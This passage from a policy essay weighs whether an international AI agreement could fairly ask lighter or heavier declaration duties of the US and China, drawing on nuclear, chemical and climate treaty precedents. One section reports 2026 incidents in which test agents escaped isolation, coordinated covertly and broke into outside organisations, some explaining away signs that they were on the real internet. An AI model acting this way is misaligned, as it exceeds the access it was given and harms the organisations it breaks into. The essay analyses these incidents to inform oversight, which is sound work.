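Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of this. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reports that China confirmed a formal dialogue on AI with the United States in May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing. The two governments announced its terms when President Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official texts, which are almost identical. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange is due by November.

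The American text calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that the two governments are discussing the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to ban.

The duties are equal but barely defined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement of the US-China channel for AI incidents, notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

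VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the views of several American specialists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

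An incident report is a much smaller commitment than a declaration under an Additional Protocol. It concerns something that has gone wrong, and a government could send one without revealing how many chips it has or what its companies are training. That probably makes equal duties easier to accept, but neither side would learn much about the other's ordinary work from these reports.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a slightly wider agenda, saying that Washington expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange could be a first step towards common safety standards, though sharing a testing method does not oblige anyone to use it or disclose the results.

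Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions that AI makes (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). None of the written statements after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two governments also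 do not appear to have announced that the formal exchange due by November had taken place.

### What Washington and Beijing say about rules

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article by Frudd (2026). But at the summit, VOA reported, he declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he intends to accept a few understandings with China but reject an international authority. That approach would rule out Belfield's agency and MIRI's technical body, but not an incident channel.

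The United States already pursues the aim of a non-proliferation agreement without having one. Bessent said in November that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. In 2025 Baker and colleagues counted more than a dozen countries under American controls on high-end chips. They suggested that checking how buyers use the chips could replace some of these bans, letting American companies sell more. The United States currently restricts other countries' supply of chips and owes them no declaration in return.

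The White House has relied on a voluntary accord at home. According to AP, President Trump and six American technology companies signed it on 29 September, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Because the accord is voluntary and is between a government and its own companies, it gives China and other states no right to information.

China's statements on the dialogue are cautious. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after the September summit, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording on "super intelligence" and that "all parties" could strengthen exchanges and seek consensus. Xi's emphasis in Shenzhen on human control is equally consistent with a safety-standards agreement and a limit on development. In these statements, China does not ask for lighter or heavier duties for the leading powers, or say what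 it would be willing to declare.

### States without frontier AI

Many other governments would enter an AI agreement with little regulation of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found nothing in South Africa that met its criteria for rules on general-purpose AI, and the South African government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Under Belfield's plan, South Africa would have to create such rules and have them certified before it could import advanced chips. A state that already regulates its developers would have much less to do to meet the same condition.

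In return, the proposals offer these states access to the technology. Belfield's proposed agency would help them obtain skills and computing infrastructure, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

The United Nations has taken some interest in both oversight and access. Belfield notes that its Secretary-General joined calls for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. Belfield also expected the UN to take over part of the work of reporting on the science of AI after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at a UN summit in September 2024. France also pressed for both oversight and access. Anne Bouverot, who led its preparations for an AI summit, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a world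 organisation that would set binding standards.

The American and Chinese texts of September contain nothing of this kind, and they include no commitments to third countries, even those affected by an accident. VOA reported that Australia has said an agent built by OpenAI breached an Australian government health data portal. If that happened again, Washington might use the new channel to warn Beijing, but the channel would not require anyone to tell Australia.

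## Could an AI agreement legitimately ask less of the leading powers?

The nuclear-weapon states have lighter duties mainly because they may lawfully possess what the inspectors are looking for. An AI agreement could use that reason only if it let the leading AI powers do something forbidden to everyone else. They could also argue that they would not join on equal terms, that declarations would give away secrets, or that inspecting the largest holders would cost too much. To judge these arguments, we need to know what makes an unequal rule legitimate.

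### Four tests

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, which gives states and people a moral reason to follow its rules even when they would have chosen different ones. Legitimacy requires less than justice, because governments disagree too much about justice to make it the condition of their support. If they refused to support any imperfect institution, there would be none left through which to make the world fairer.

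Buchanan and Keohane's standard, though not written with declaration duties in mind, combines with other writing on fairness in the nuclear order to suggest four tests for an unequal duty: consent, a public reason, benefit to the parties with heavier duties, and a way to revise the inequality.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, but Buchanan and Keohane think consent alone does little to show that an institution is legitimate. A government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to an institution. A weak state's consent may also be barely voluntary, because staying out of a body like the WTO would harm it so much. They therefore treat the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights as normally necessary, but never sufficient. On this view, China's signature on an AI agreement would matter a great deal in practice but add little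 legitimacy, while the signatures of Japan and Brazil would add some. If Brazil would lose its chip imports by refusing, as under Belfield's plan, its signature would be weak evidence that it thought the terms fair.

The second test is whether the stronger parties can defend the inequality in public. Buchanan and Keohane expect institutions to justify their most controversial policies openly and to give critics time to respond. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald accepts that international rules can require more of some states than others if the inequality has "a principled basis". If the only basis is the self-interest of a powerful few, she writes, the arrangement loses its legitimacy. The reason should also relate to the agreement's purpose. Otherwise, a powerful state could defend almost any exemption by pointing to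 some unrelated good it does.

An institution should also provide benefits that its members could not get without it. Buchanan and Keohane also count it against an institution if a much better one is feasible. An agreement could pass this test overall and still leave the states with the heaviest duties worse off. Buchanan and Keohane concede that their minimum moral requirement, a ban on serious human rights violations, does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate institutions and take too much of the benefit. If duties are unequal, the parties that carry more should therefore do better than they would with no agreement, and better than under any more equal agreement that governments could realistically reach.

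Finally, the arrangement must be open to change. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to have enough information to challenge an institution's goals and whom it answers to. Tannenwald argues that the NPT's inequality is legitimate only as a temporary measure, whose end may be distant but "cannot be nonexistent".

These authors define legitimacy somewhat differently. Buchanan and Keohane ask whether an institution deserves support, whereas Tannenwald defines legitimacy as a general belief that a rule is proper and ought to be obeyed. A well-justified lighter tier could therefore meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard but not Tannenwald's if most governments resented it. Tannenwald also makes equity part of legitimacy, while Buchanan and Keohane treat the two separately. A commentary in the Hiroshima Report (2013) is closer to Tannenwald, since it requires a balance of compliance that the parties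 themselves feel is fair. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues for a less demanding standard, under which international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not come from a free and fair agreement.

Some writers doubt that fairness matters here. Christopher Ford, in New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots*, refers to the "supposed unfairness" of the nuclear rules and notes that disputes over other technologies have not usually been argued in moral terms. Tannenwald says such critics believe that governments seek nuclear weapons for security and that complaints about unfairness are an excuse. She replies that many states with no interest in nuclear weapons make the same complaints. Even if the critics are right about why states build weapons, a government that resents a treaty may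 still refuse to declare more under it.

### Little to discover

The main nuclear argument for lighter duties has four premises:

1. The NPT forbids nuclear weapons to non-nuclear-weapon states but not to the five nuclear-weapon states.
2. Declarations exist mainly to help the IAEA detect forbidden weapons work.
3. Weapons work inside a nuclear-weapon state is not forbidden, so its declarations can serve only indirect ends, such as exposing a programme in another country.
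4. A state should not have to declare more than the purpose of the declarations requires.

It follows that the five nuclear-weapon states may declare less. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations wrote in 2004 that the IAEA understands that the United States may engage in nuclear weapons activities, and that there is "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here". The committee was reassuring senators about the prospect of more inspections, but its reasoning can also be used to defend lighter duties.

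Inspectors have little to discover in the United States, rather than nothing, because the treaty does bind the five nuclear-weapon states in two ways. Article I forbids them to help other states get nuclear weapons, and their reports of exports and joint projects could help to expose a secret transfer. Article VI commits them to negotiate on disarmament, but no institution monitors disarmament as the IAEA monitors non-proliferation. According to Tannenwald, non-nuclear-weapon states regularly propose creating one, and the nuclear powers firmly reject the idea. Inspectors have so little to discover partly because the five have refused duties that would need checking. If the five signed a treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons, inspectors would have a direct reason to visit an American enrichment plant.

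The principle that a state should declare only what the purpose requires can also be disputed. In 1967 Japan and West Germany wanted American companies to carry the same burden as their own, whether or not inspectors found anything. Tannenwald points out that the IAEA spends money on safeguards in Canada and Germany, which are not the greatest risks, because treating like cases alike has symbolic value. If that value justifies inspections in Canada, it is also some reason to inspect the United States. A defender of the five nuclear-weapon states could reply that the cases are not alike, since Canada has promised to have no nuclear weapons and the United States has not.

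The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise, that the five may legitimately keep nuclear weapons while others may not. If they may, lighter declarations follow fairly easily, but nothing in the argument shows that they may. Tannenwald finds the justification in the treaty's bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and the five promised to work towards giving up theirs. If the five do not keep that promise, the case for their weapons weakens, and so does the case for their lighter declarations.

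### The argument under three AI agreements

Whether there would be little to discover in the United States or China depends on what an AI agreement forbids them.

| Kind of agreement | What it would forbid the leading powers | What inspectors could discover there |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Helping other states acquire advanced AI | Diverted chips, leaked models, undeclared foreign customers |
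| Development limit | The same dangerous training as everyone else | Forbidden training runs |
| Safety standards | Training or releasing models without the agreed tests and protection | Untested or badly protected models |

The argument for asking less of the leading powers is strongest under a non-proliferation agreement. If a treaty let the United States and China train the most capable models and barred other parties from doing so, an American training run would be lawful, and its details would reveal no violation. The two leaders could reasonably accept a version of the partner condition and declare only chip exports, joint projects and foreign customers of their data centers.

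Even then, the inspectorate would need some information about lawful activity at home, because a domestic inventory helps to detect chips smuggled abroad. Suppose companies in a leading state take delivery of 1 million chips in a year, and the government reports 300,000 exports. If it declares nothing else, inspectors have to assume that the other 700,000 are still in the country. If it also declares 650,000 chips in domestic data centers, they know that 50,000 are unaccounted for and may have gone to a forbidden buyer.

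AI models can also spread in ways that centrifuges cannot, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy if a thief takes it or the company publishes it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download, and how such releases give advanced capability to countries that could never have trained the model themselves. A non-proliferation agreement would miss both theft and publication unless the leading powers declared how they protect their models and which ones they plan to release. They could still leave out much else, including the purpose of each lawful training run.

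Deciding who belongs in the permitted class would also be harder. The NPT based its class on having set off a nuclear explosion before 1967, which is a public event with a date. AI has no such event, and a line drawn by share of compute would have to put China on the same side as the United States, even though the United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022.

Under a **development limit** the argument fails at the first premise, because the limit binds everyone. An American training run above it would be as unlawful as a Japanese one, and much easier to hide. MIRI's draft treaty bans new models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. At half its peak speed, one H100 chip performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so:

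10^24 ÷ (1.3 × 10^21) ≈ 780 chips for a month

A state with 5,000 of these chips would have to hide about 16 percent of them for a month to reach the limit. If ChinaTalk's very uncertain estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is right, China would have to hide about 0.03 percent of its total, which could pass for a counting error. If the largest holders could leave things out of their declarations, the limit would be least reliable for the states that could most easily break it.

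The five nuclear-weapon states got lighter inspection under the NPT because the prohibition itself was unequal. Tannenwald notes that the chemical weapons ban, by contrast, applies to all parties alike, with the same verification procedures for each. Powerful states did not get lighter inspection under that treaty.

The United States and China might still prefer to declare their training runs only to each other. This would give them an assurance that the other parties lacked, and those parties would have to trust the two countries. Even if the two told each other a great deal, their duty towards third countries would be lighter, and that would need its own justification, most likely the need for secrecy.

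The argument is no stronger for a **safety-standards agreement**. An unsafe model can do harm whoever trained it, and the companies most likely to train one are in the leading states. Belfield thinks oversight of frontier AI can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. If the American and Chinese ones were exempt, the international agency would have very few left to check.

A leading power could answer that its own regulator already does the checking. This is a fair reason for an international agency to rely on that regulator's reports and send fewer inspectors. But the argument depends on how good the regulator is, so Japan or Britain could claim the same treatment if their regulators were as good, while a leading power with a weak regulator could not.

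### Would the leaders refuse to join?

The United States and China know that an agreement without them would cover very little, because they have so much of the world's AI compute. In 1997 the five nuclear-weapon states said they would accept nothing beyond the British text, and the other governments gave way on most points. On this argument, the other parties to an AI agreement should likewise accept lighter duties for the leading powers if those powers would not join otherwise.

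One can object that this describes bargaining power but does not justify lighter duties for the leaders. If a government refuses to join without special treatment, others have a motive to agree, but the only justification offered is its own refusal. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish rules that states follow because they think them legitimate from rules they follow out of self-interest or under coercion, and this seems to be the second kind.

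However, Buchanan and Keohane themselves provide part of a good reply. In arguing that no single state should have a veto over an institution's legitimacy, they observe that powerful states generally threaten weak ones less by dominating institutions than by what they do outside them. A small country might sensibly prefer an agreement to none, even if the United States declared only its chip exports under it. The justification then lies in what the small country gains. Lefkowitz's lower standard leads to the same result.

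I think the reply works only if the leaders' participation is still valuable to the other parties when the leaders have lighter duties. It would be in a non-proliferation agreement, because a state that supplies chips and reports its exports helps the inspectorate a great deal. In an agreement to limit development, a leader that declared little would contribute mainly a promise that nobody could check, and the other parties would get almost nothing in return for their heavier duties.

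The refusal also has to be genuine, but a leading power has good reason to understate how much it would accept, and other governments cannot easily tell whether it is doing so. In 1997 the United States, the most powerful of the five nuclear-weapon states, offered the most, while Russia and China would not accept visits. This suggests that having nuclear weapons did not in itself prevent a state from accepting more, although nobody knows whether Russia and China would have given way under pressure.

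Concessions can also encourage others to hold out. India tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, and for about thirty years the United States refused to trade in nuclear technology with such states. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India this trade if it separated its civilian and military facilities and put the civilian ones under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, made an exception for India in 2008. The deal brought more facilities under inspection. But Tannenwald recounts that Pakistan then asked for the same exception, did not get it, and cited the unequal treatment when it blocked talks on a treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons.

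States other than the leading powers can also refuse. Tannenwald describes an NPT review conference at which the nuclear powers failed to persuade the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, to accept stronger inspections that would have fallen mainly on states without nuclear weapons. In 2013 Brazil's delegate told a preparatory meeting that the parties should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between states with and without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that gained the United States' support by asking less of it could lose Brazil's support for the same reason.

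### Would declarations reveal too much?

A detailed declaration could show other parties how to build what the agreement is meant to keep from them. The code and data that governments would hand over under MIRI's draft would be valuable to any state trying to catch up. A declaration could also expose military work. In nuclear law, Article I of the NPT addresses the first danger, and the American national security exclusion addresses the second.

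The argument that declarations could spread dangerous knowledge is strong for code, data and training methods. It is weak for much of what an AI declaration would contain, such as a chip inventory or a list of data centers, because these don't show anyone how to train a model. Countries other than the leaders, such as Japan and Poland, also have military secrets. If every party could protect the same kinds of information, the agreement would not need a separate class for the United States and China, which would benefit most because they have the most to protect.

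A leading power might reply that its secrets are more dangerous than other countries'. A leak of the best training methods would do more damage than a leak of ordinary ones, and even a data center's location and power supply could help an enemy choose targets. That is true, and it supports stricter handling of such information, with fewer people allowed to see it and more use of managed access. A useful precedent is the illustrative list that the United States and the IAEA agreed on alongside the American protocol. It describes measures the United States may take to protect sensitive activities during a visit, so inspectors have some idea of what to expect.

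A broad exclusion, under which a state withholds whatever it considers sensitive, is harder to defend. Other countries can tolerate the American nuclear exclusion because the weapons work it covers is lawful. But under a limit on AI development, a military data center with 780 good chips could be used to break the ban in a month. If its government alone decides what to exclude, other countries cannot tell a legitimate secret from a violation. The secrecy argument therefore supports a broad exclusion only where there would also be few violations to find.

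Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, which entitles the buyer to suspect that something is wrong. They are writing about institutions and their critics, but a government has much the same reason to suspect another government that withholds information. They accept that openness sometimes does harm, so they propose a strong presumption in favour of it that good reasons can overcome. A government that withholds information should at least have to say what kind of harm it fears.

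### Does it cost too much to inspect the largest holders?

Russia complained in 1996 that monitoring the nuclear-weapon states would be too expensive. The complaint had some merit, because inspectors would find little there. But under an AI agreement that limited development or set safety standards, inspectors would have the most to find among the largest holders.

Large data centers may also be relatively cheap to inspect per chip. A single team can inspect a data center with 100,000 chips in one visit, under one set of access arrangements, while the same number of chips in buildings of 5,000 each would require twenty visits. Counting the chips takes longer in the large building, but inspectors travel and prepare only once. Inspecting the United States would probably still cost the most in total, but less per chip than inspecting a country with many small facilities.

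The total still matters to an agency with a fixed budget. One way to reduce it is to inspect a random sample. Take a leading state with 200 large data centers, of which inspectors visit 20 each year:

| Data centers breaking the rules | Chance that inspectors visit at least one of them in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent |
| 10 | about 66 percent |

Inspecting a sample of data centers could work tolerably well for a safety standard that a careless company might breach at several sites. It would work poorly against a single secret training run, which the inspectorate would need continuous monitoring or other evidence to detect. A state with ten large data centers could receive one visit a year, so each would face the same 10 percent chance of inspection. Cost is therefore a reason to sample at the same rate everywhere, and it does not justify a lower rate or a shorter declaration for the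 leading powers.

### Do lighter duties entrench a monopoly?

Critics of a lighter tier could say that it would turn a temporary lead into a permanent privilege. A company in an ordinary state might have to disclose its plans and wait for approval while its American competitor went ahead. The leading powers might read everyone else's declarations while declaring little themselves. If they also controlled amendments to the agreement, they could block any change to these terms.

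The history of the NPT gives this charge some support. In Tannenwald's account, the treaty was supposed to lead to a world without nuclear weapons but has become a way of managing the existing order in the nuclear powers' interests. When the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, Egypt helped win the Arab states' support in return for a resolution that called on all states in the Middle East to join. The parties did not act on the resolution until 2010, when they agreed to hold a regional conference by 2012. The conference did not take place, and in 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a treaty meeting. Its ambassador complained that the others expected Egypt to stand by its concessions while agreed outcomes were not carried out.

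Disarmament followed a similar course. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states accepted thirteen practical steps toward disarmament, but at the 2005 review conference the United States and others refused to acknowledge them as an obligation. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty no longer needed extending, the non-nuclear-weapon states had lost their best chance to make their continued support conditional.

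Non-nuclear-weapon states also came under pressure to give up more. The NPT lets them enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, but the United States has encouraged some partners to renounce enrichment. The United Arab Emirates did so in a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement. South Korea resisted similar limits, and thought it unfair that Japan, another American ally, could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Tannenwald writes that many non-nuclear-weapon states saw the new norm as the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge behind them, though she acknowledges good security reasons to limit enrichment.

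By 2026 the promise of disarmament looked weaker still. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* reports that for the first time since 1972 no agreement limits the size of the American and Russian arsenals. The last such treaty, New START, expired in February. The final draft at that year's review conference had no specific or dated commitments on disarmament, and the association mainly blames the five nuclear-weapon states for this. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), an AFP report, negotiators had removed a direct call on Washington and Moscow to start talks on a successor to New START.

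*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran, and the failures of 2015 and 2022 to regional issues as well. The conference's failure is therefore weak evidence that the disarmament grievance is breaking the treaty, though the empty draft is better evidence that the grievance is justified.

Tannenwald argues that non-nuclear-weapon states refuse new duties because they consider them unfair, and rarely because they doubt that the duties would work, though she allows that security and economic interests also play a part. Still, nearly all the world's states remain parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and resentment of unequal duties has evidently not stopped most of them from accepting an Additional Protocol, which adds substantial inspection duties. But that resentment has made it harder to persuade the remaining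 states, including Egypt and Brazil, and to agree on anything further.

Access to AI computing is already very unequal. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the kind of chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, against 52 in all other countries combined. He argues that if rich countries restrict downloadable models without offering a supervised alternative, other countries will become more dependent on foreign providers, and some use will move to places where nobody can monitor it. Because his argument is about restrictions on models, his evidence shows how dependent other countries are but doesn't prove that lighter declarations for the leading powers would make them more dependent.

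Gomes considers the objection that the gap could close by itself. He reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but points out that this is the cost of using a model someone else has trained. Training the most advanced models still takes facilities that few countries have.

Shorter declarations alone would probably do little to preserve a monopoly, but a ban on buying chips or training large models would do far more. A non-proliferation agreement would combine the two: the leaders would keep their advanced AI and declare less about it, while other states gave up the chance to catch up. This makes the nuclear precedent awkward to copy, because the charge of entrenchment is most serious in the kind of agreement where there really is little to discover in the leading states.

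The leading powers would therefore owe the other parties something in return, and the NPT suggests that a general promise is not enough. Article VI sets no date for disarmament, and nobody inspects progress towards it. In an AI agreement, the leading powers might commit to sharing access to advanced models for permitted uses, or to ending their lighter declaration duties by a certain date. Either commitment would be more credible if an independent body reported on whether they kept it.

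The parties would also need a way to change who counts as a leader. Under the NPT, India can still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, decades after its first nuclear test. An AI agreement that named the United States and China as the leaders would have the same problem as soon as a third country overtook one of them.

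## Could it legitimately ask more of them?

If an agreement limits AI development or sets safety standards, most of the arguments for asking less of the leading AI powers fail, because inspectors would have the most to find in the United States and China. That doesn't settle whether these two countries should do more than other parties. An argument for heavier duties could be that most of the danger arises there, that they can best afford the work, or that they gain the most from the technology.

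### Where the danger has come from

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution, and agents stuck on them searched other organisations' computers for answers. They took full control of one Hugging Face server and obtained some private data.

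METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation mainly covered one week and left out the agents' earlier escapes during training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

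OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three of the company's models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A wider search later found a fourth case, from January 2026.

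Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the supplier, since one outside partner had built all four exercises. The two explanations are compatible, because either a properly sealed environment or a model that stopped when it saw that its target was real would have prevented the break-ins.

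The most important fact for declaration duties is that all this happened inside the developers' own testing, where the usual safeguards were off. An agreement that covered only released models would not have applied to OpenAI's research model.

The developers also held nearly all the evidence. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the first security alert in July did not grasp what this meant. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught its incidents. The January case went unnoticed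 for about seven months. If neither the victim nor the developer can be relied on to notice, there is a good case for requiring developers to search their records and report what they find. That duty would fall mostly on the states where they do this testing.

These reports come from American companies that looked for such incidents, so they don't show how often Chinese developers' agents have done the same. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* also mentions incidents involving agents from Google and Meta, both American companies.

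The danger also doesn't always stay where a company builds the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its research model's abilities soon. If OpenAI is right, incidents like these could start in any country with enough chips, and this reason for singling out two states would weaken.

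### Who can pay and who gains

Checking advanced AI systems thoroughly is expensive. To look for further break-ins, Anthropic ran a filter over 481 million transcripts and had its own model review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. Few governments without a leading developer could do work on that scale.

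Even the same duty can burden companies very unequally. Suppose that declaring a training run and having outsiders review it costs $2 million. That adds 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run and 20 percent to the cost of a $10 million run.

The AI leaders' greater wealth is a better reason for them to pay more than to declare more. If Kenya cannot afford to count its chips, richer parties can pay someone to count them, and Kenya's declaration will be as complete as any other. The 1992 UN climate convention similarly requires developed countries to pay the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports. Basing declaration duties on wealth would also single out the wrong states, since Norway is far richer per person than China but is not an AI leader.

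Basing declaration duties on who gains is harder still to justify. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute and probably get much of the benefit, but benefiting more from AI does not make a country's chip inventory more useful to inspectors. The argument works better as a reason for privileged countries to pay more. If a non-proliferation agreement let only those two countries keep advanced AI, the others could fairly ask them to fund the inspectorate.

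Under a development limit, the United States would lose its lead, so the argument from gain would be much weaker. The argument from danger would be at its strongest under such a limit.

### Chemical weapons: the possessor declares and pays

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits chemical weapons for all its parties. Each party had to declare whether it had any within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. A state with none had little more to report in that part of its declaration. A possessor had to give the weapons' location, total quantity and a detailed inventory, and submit a plan for destroying them. It also had to declare any production facility it had possessed since 1946.

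Under Articles IV and V of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that possess chemical weapons pay to destroy their weapons and production facilities. They also pay for verifying the destruction, unless the convention's Executive Council decides otherwise. All parties share the cost of routine inspections in the ordinary chemical industry through the budget of the organisation that carries them out.

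Russia and the United States had declared more than nine tenths of the world's known stockpile, so they had by far the heaviest duties. The convention does not put either of them in a special class, and the same declaration rules apply to Switzerland, which has much less to declare. This fits the argument from danger well, because the duty depends on what a state has and ends when the state gets rid of it.

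The drafters of an AI agreement could similarly ask every party to list its large data centers. The United States would have many to list and Kenya perhaps none. One weakness is that states themselves declare whether they are possessors. A government that hides its stockpile avoids the inspections and the bill, and a state just above a compute threshold would have a similar reason to undercount its chips.

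The cost rule also proved negotiable. Russia struggled to pay for destroying its weapons, and the United States, Germany, Britain and others helped fund the work. Both large possessors missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

The strong parties also limited the duties they had accepted. The convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violation anywhere in another party's territory. But the US law implementing the convention lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI agreement gave the leading states heavier duties, their domestic laws could create similar exceptions.

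A more serious difference is that the United States and China very much want their AI, while the two largest possessors under the convention accepted heavy duties concerning weapons they no longer wanted. Before the convention took effect, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of what they had.

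### New START: two states report to each other

From 2011, the New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and gave the two countries reporting and inspection duties that Britain, France and China did not have. Twice a year, each side gave the other data on the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. They also notified each other when these moved or changed status, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

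Under New START, the United States and Russia, the two most heavily armed states, had to disclose more than any other country, and they agreed because each got the same information from the other. The United States and China might accept detailed declarations about training runs for the same reason. Other countries got much less out of New START because most of the data went only to the two parties. A similar AI agreement would do little for a country such as Australia unless the United States and China also had to report to an international body.

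New START also shows how easily such an exchange can collapse. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the United States withheld most of its own data in response. The treaty has now expired, so the exchange is only a precedent.

China's position on nuclear arms control would complicate any attempt to copy New START in an AI agreement. When the United States wanted China to join talks on a successor to that treaty, China refused because its arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could make the same argument about AI, since it has far less compute than the United States. It could then say that the heavy duties belong to the United States alone.

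### Climate reporting: from two lists to common rules

Annex I of the 1992 climate convention listed the developed countries and those of the former Soviet bloc. These countries had to submit a yearly inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions, which expert teams reviewed. Developing countries reported far less often, and their reports depended partly on getting money to prepare them.

Annex I did not change as countries' emissions changed. China became the world's largest emitter around 2006 but was not on the list. By the end of 2012 it had submitted two national inventories under the convention, for 1994 and 2005, while Germany submitted one every year. The rule was meant to get the most information from the countries most responsible for the problem, but it got very little from the largest emitter.

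The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved towards common reporting rules. Article 13 and the detailed rules of 2018 require nearly every party to submit a report every two years, with the first due by the end of 2024. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

Other developing countries may use certain flexibilities if they lack the capacity to meet the full standard. For example, they may report on three greenhouse gases, while developed countries report on seven. Each country decides for itself whether it needs a flexibility, but it has to say which provision it is using, explain what it cannot yet do, and estimate when it will improve. Developed countries still have one heavier duty, which is to report on the finance they provide to others.

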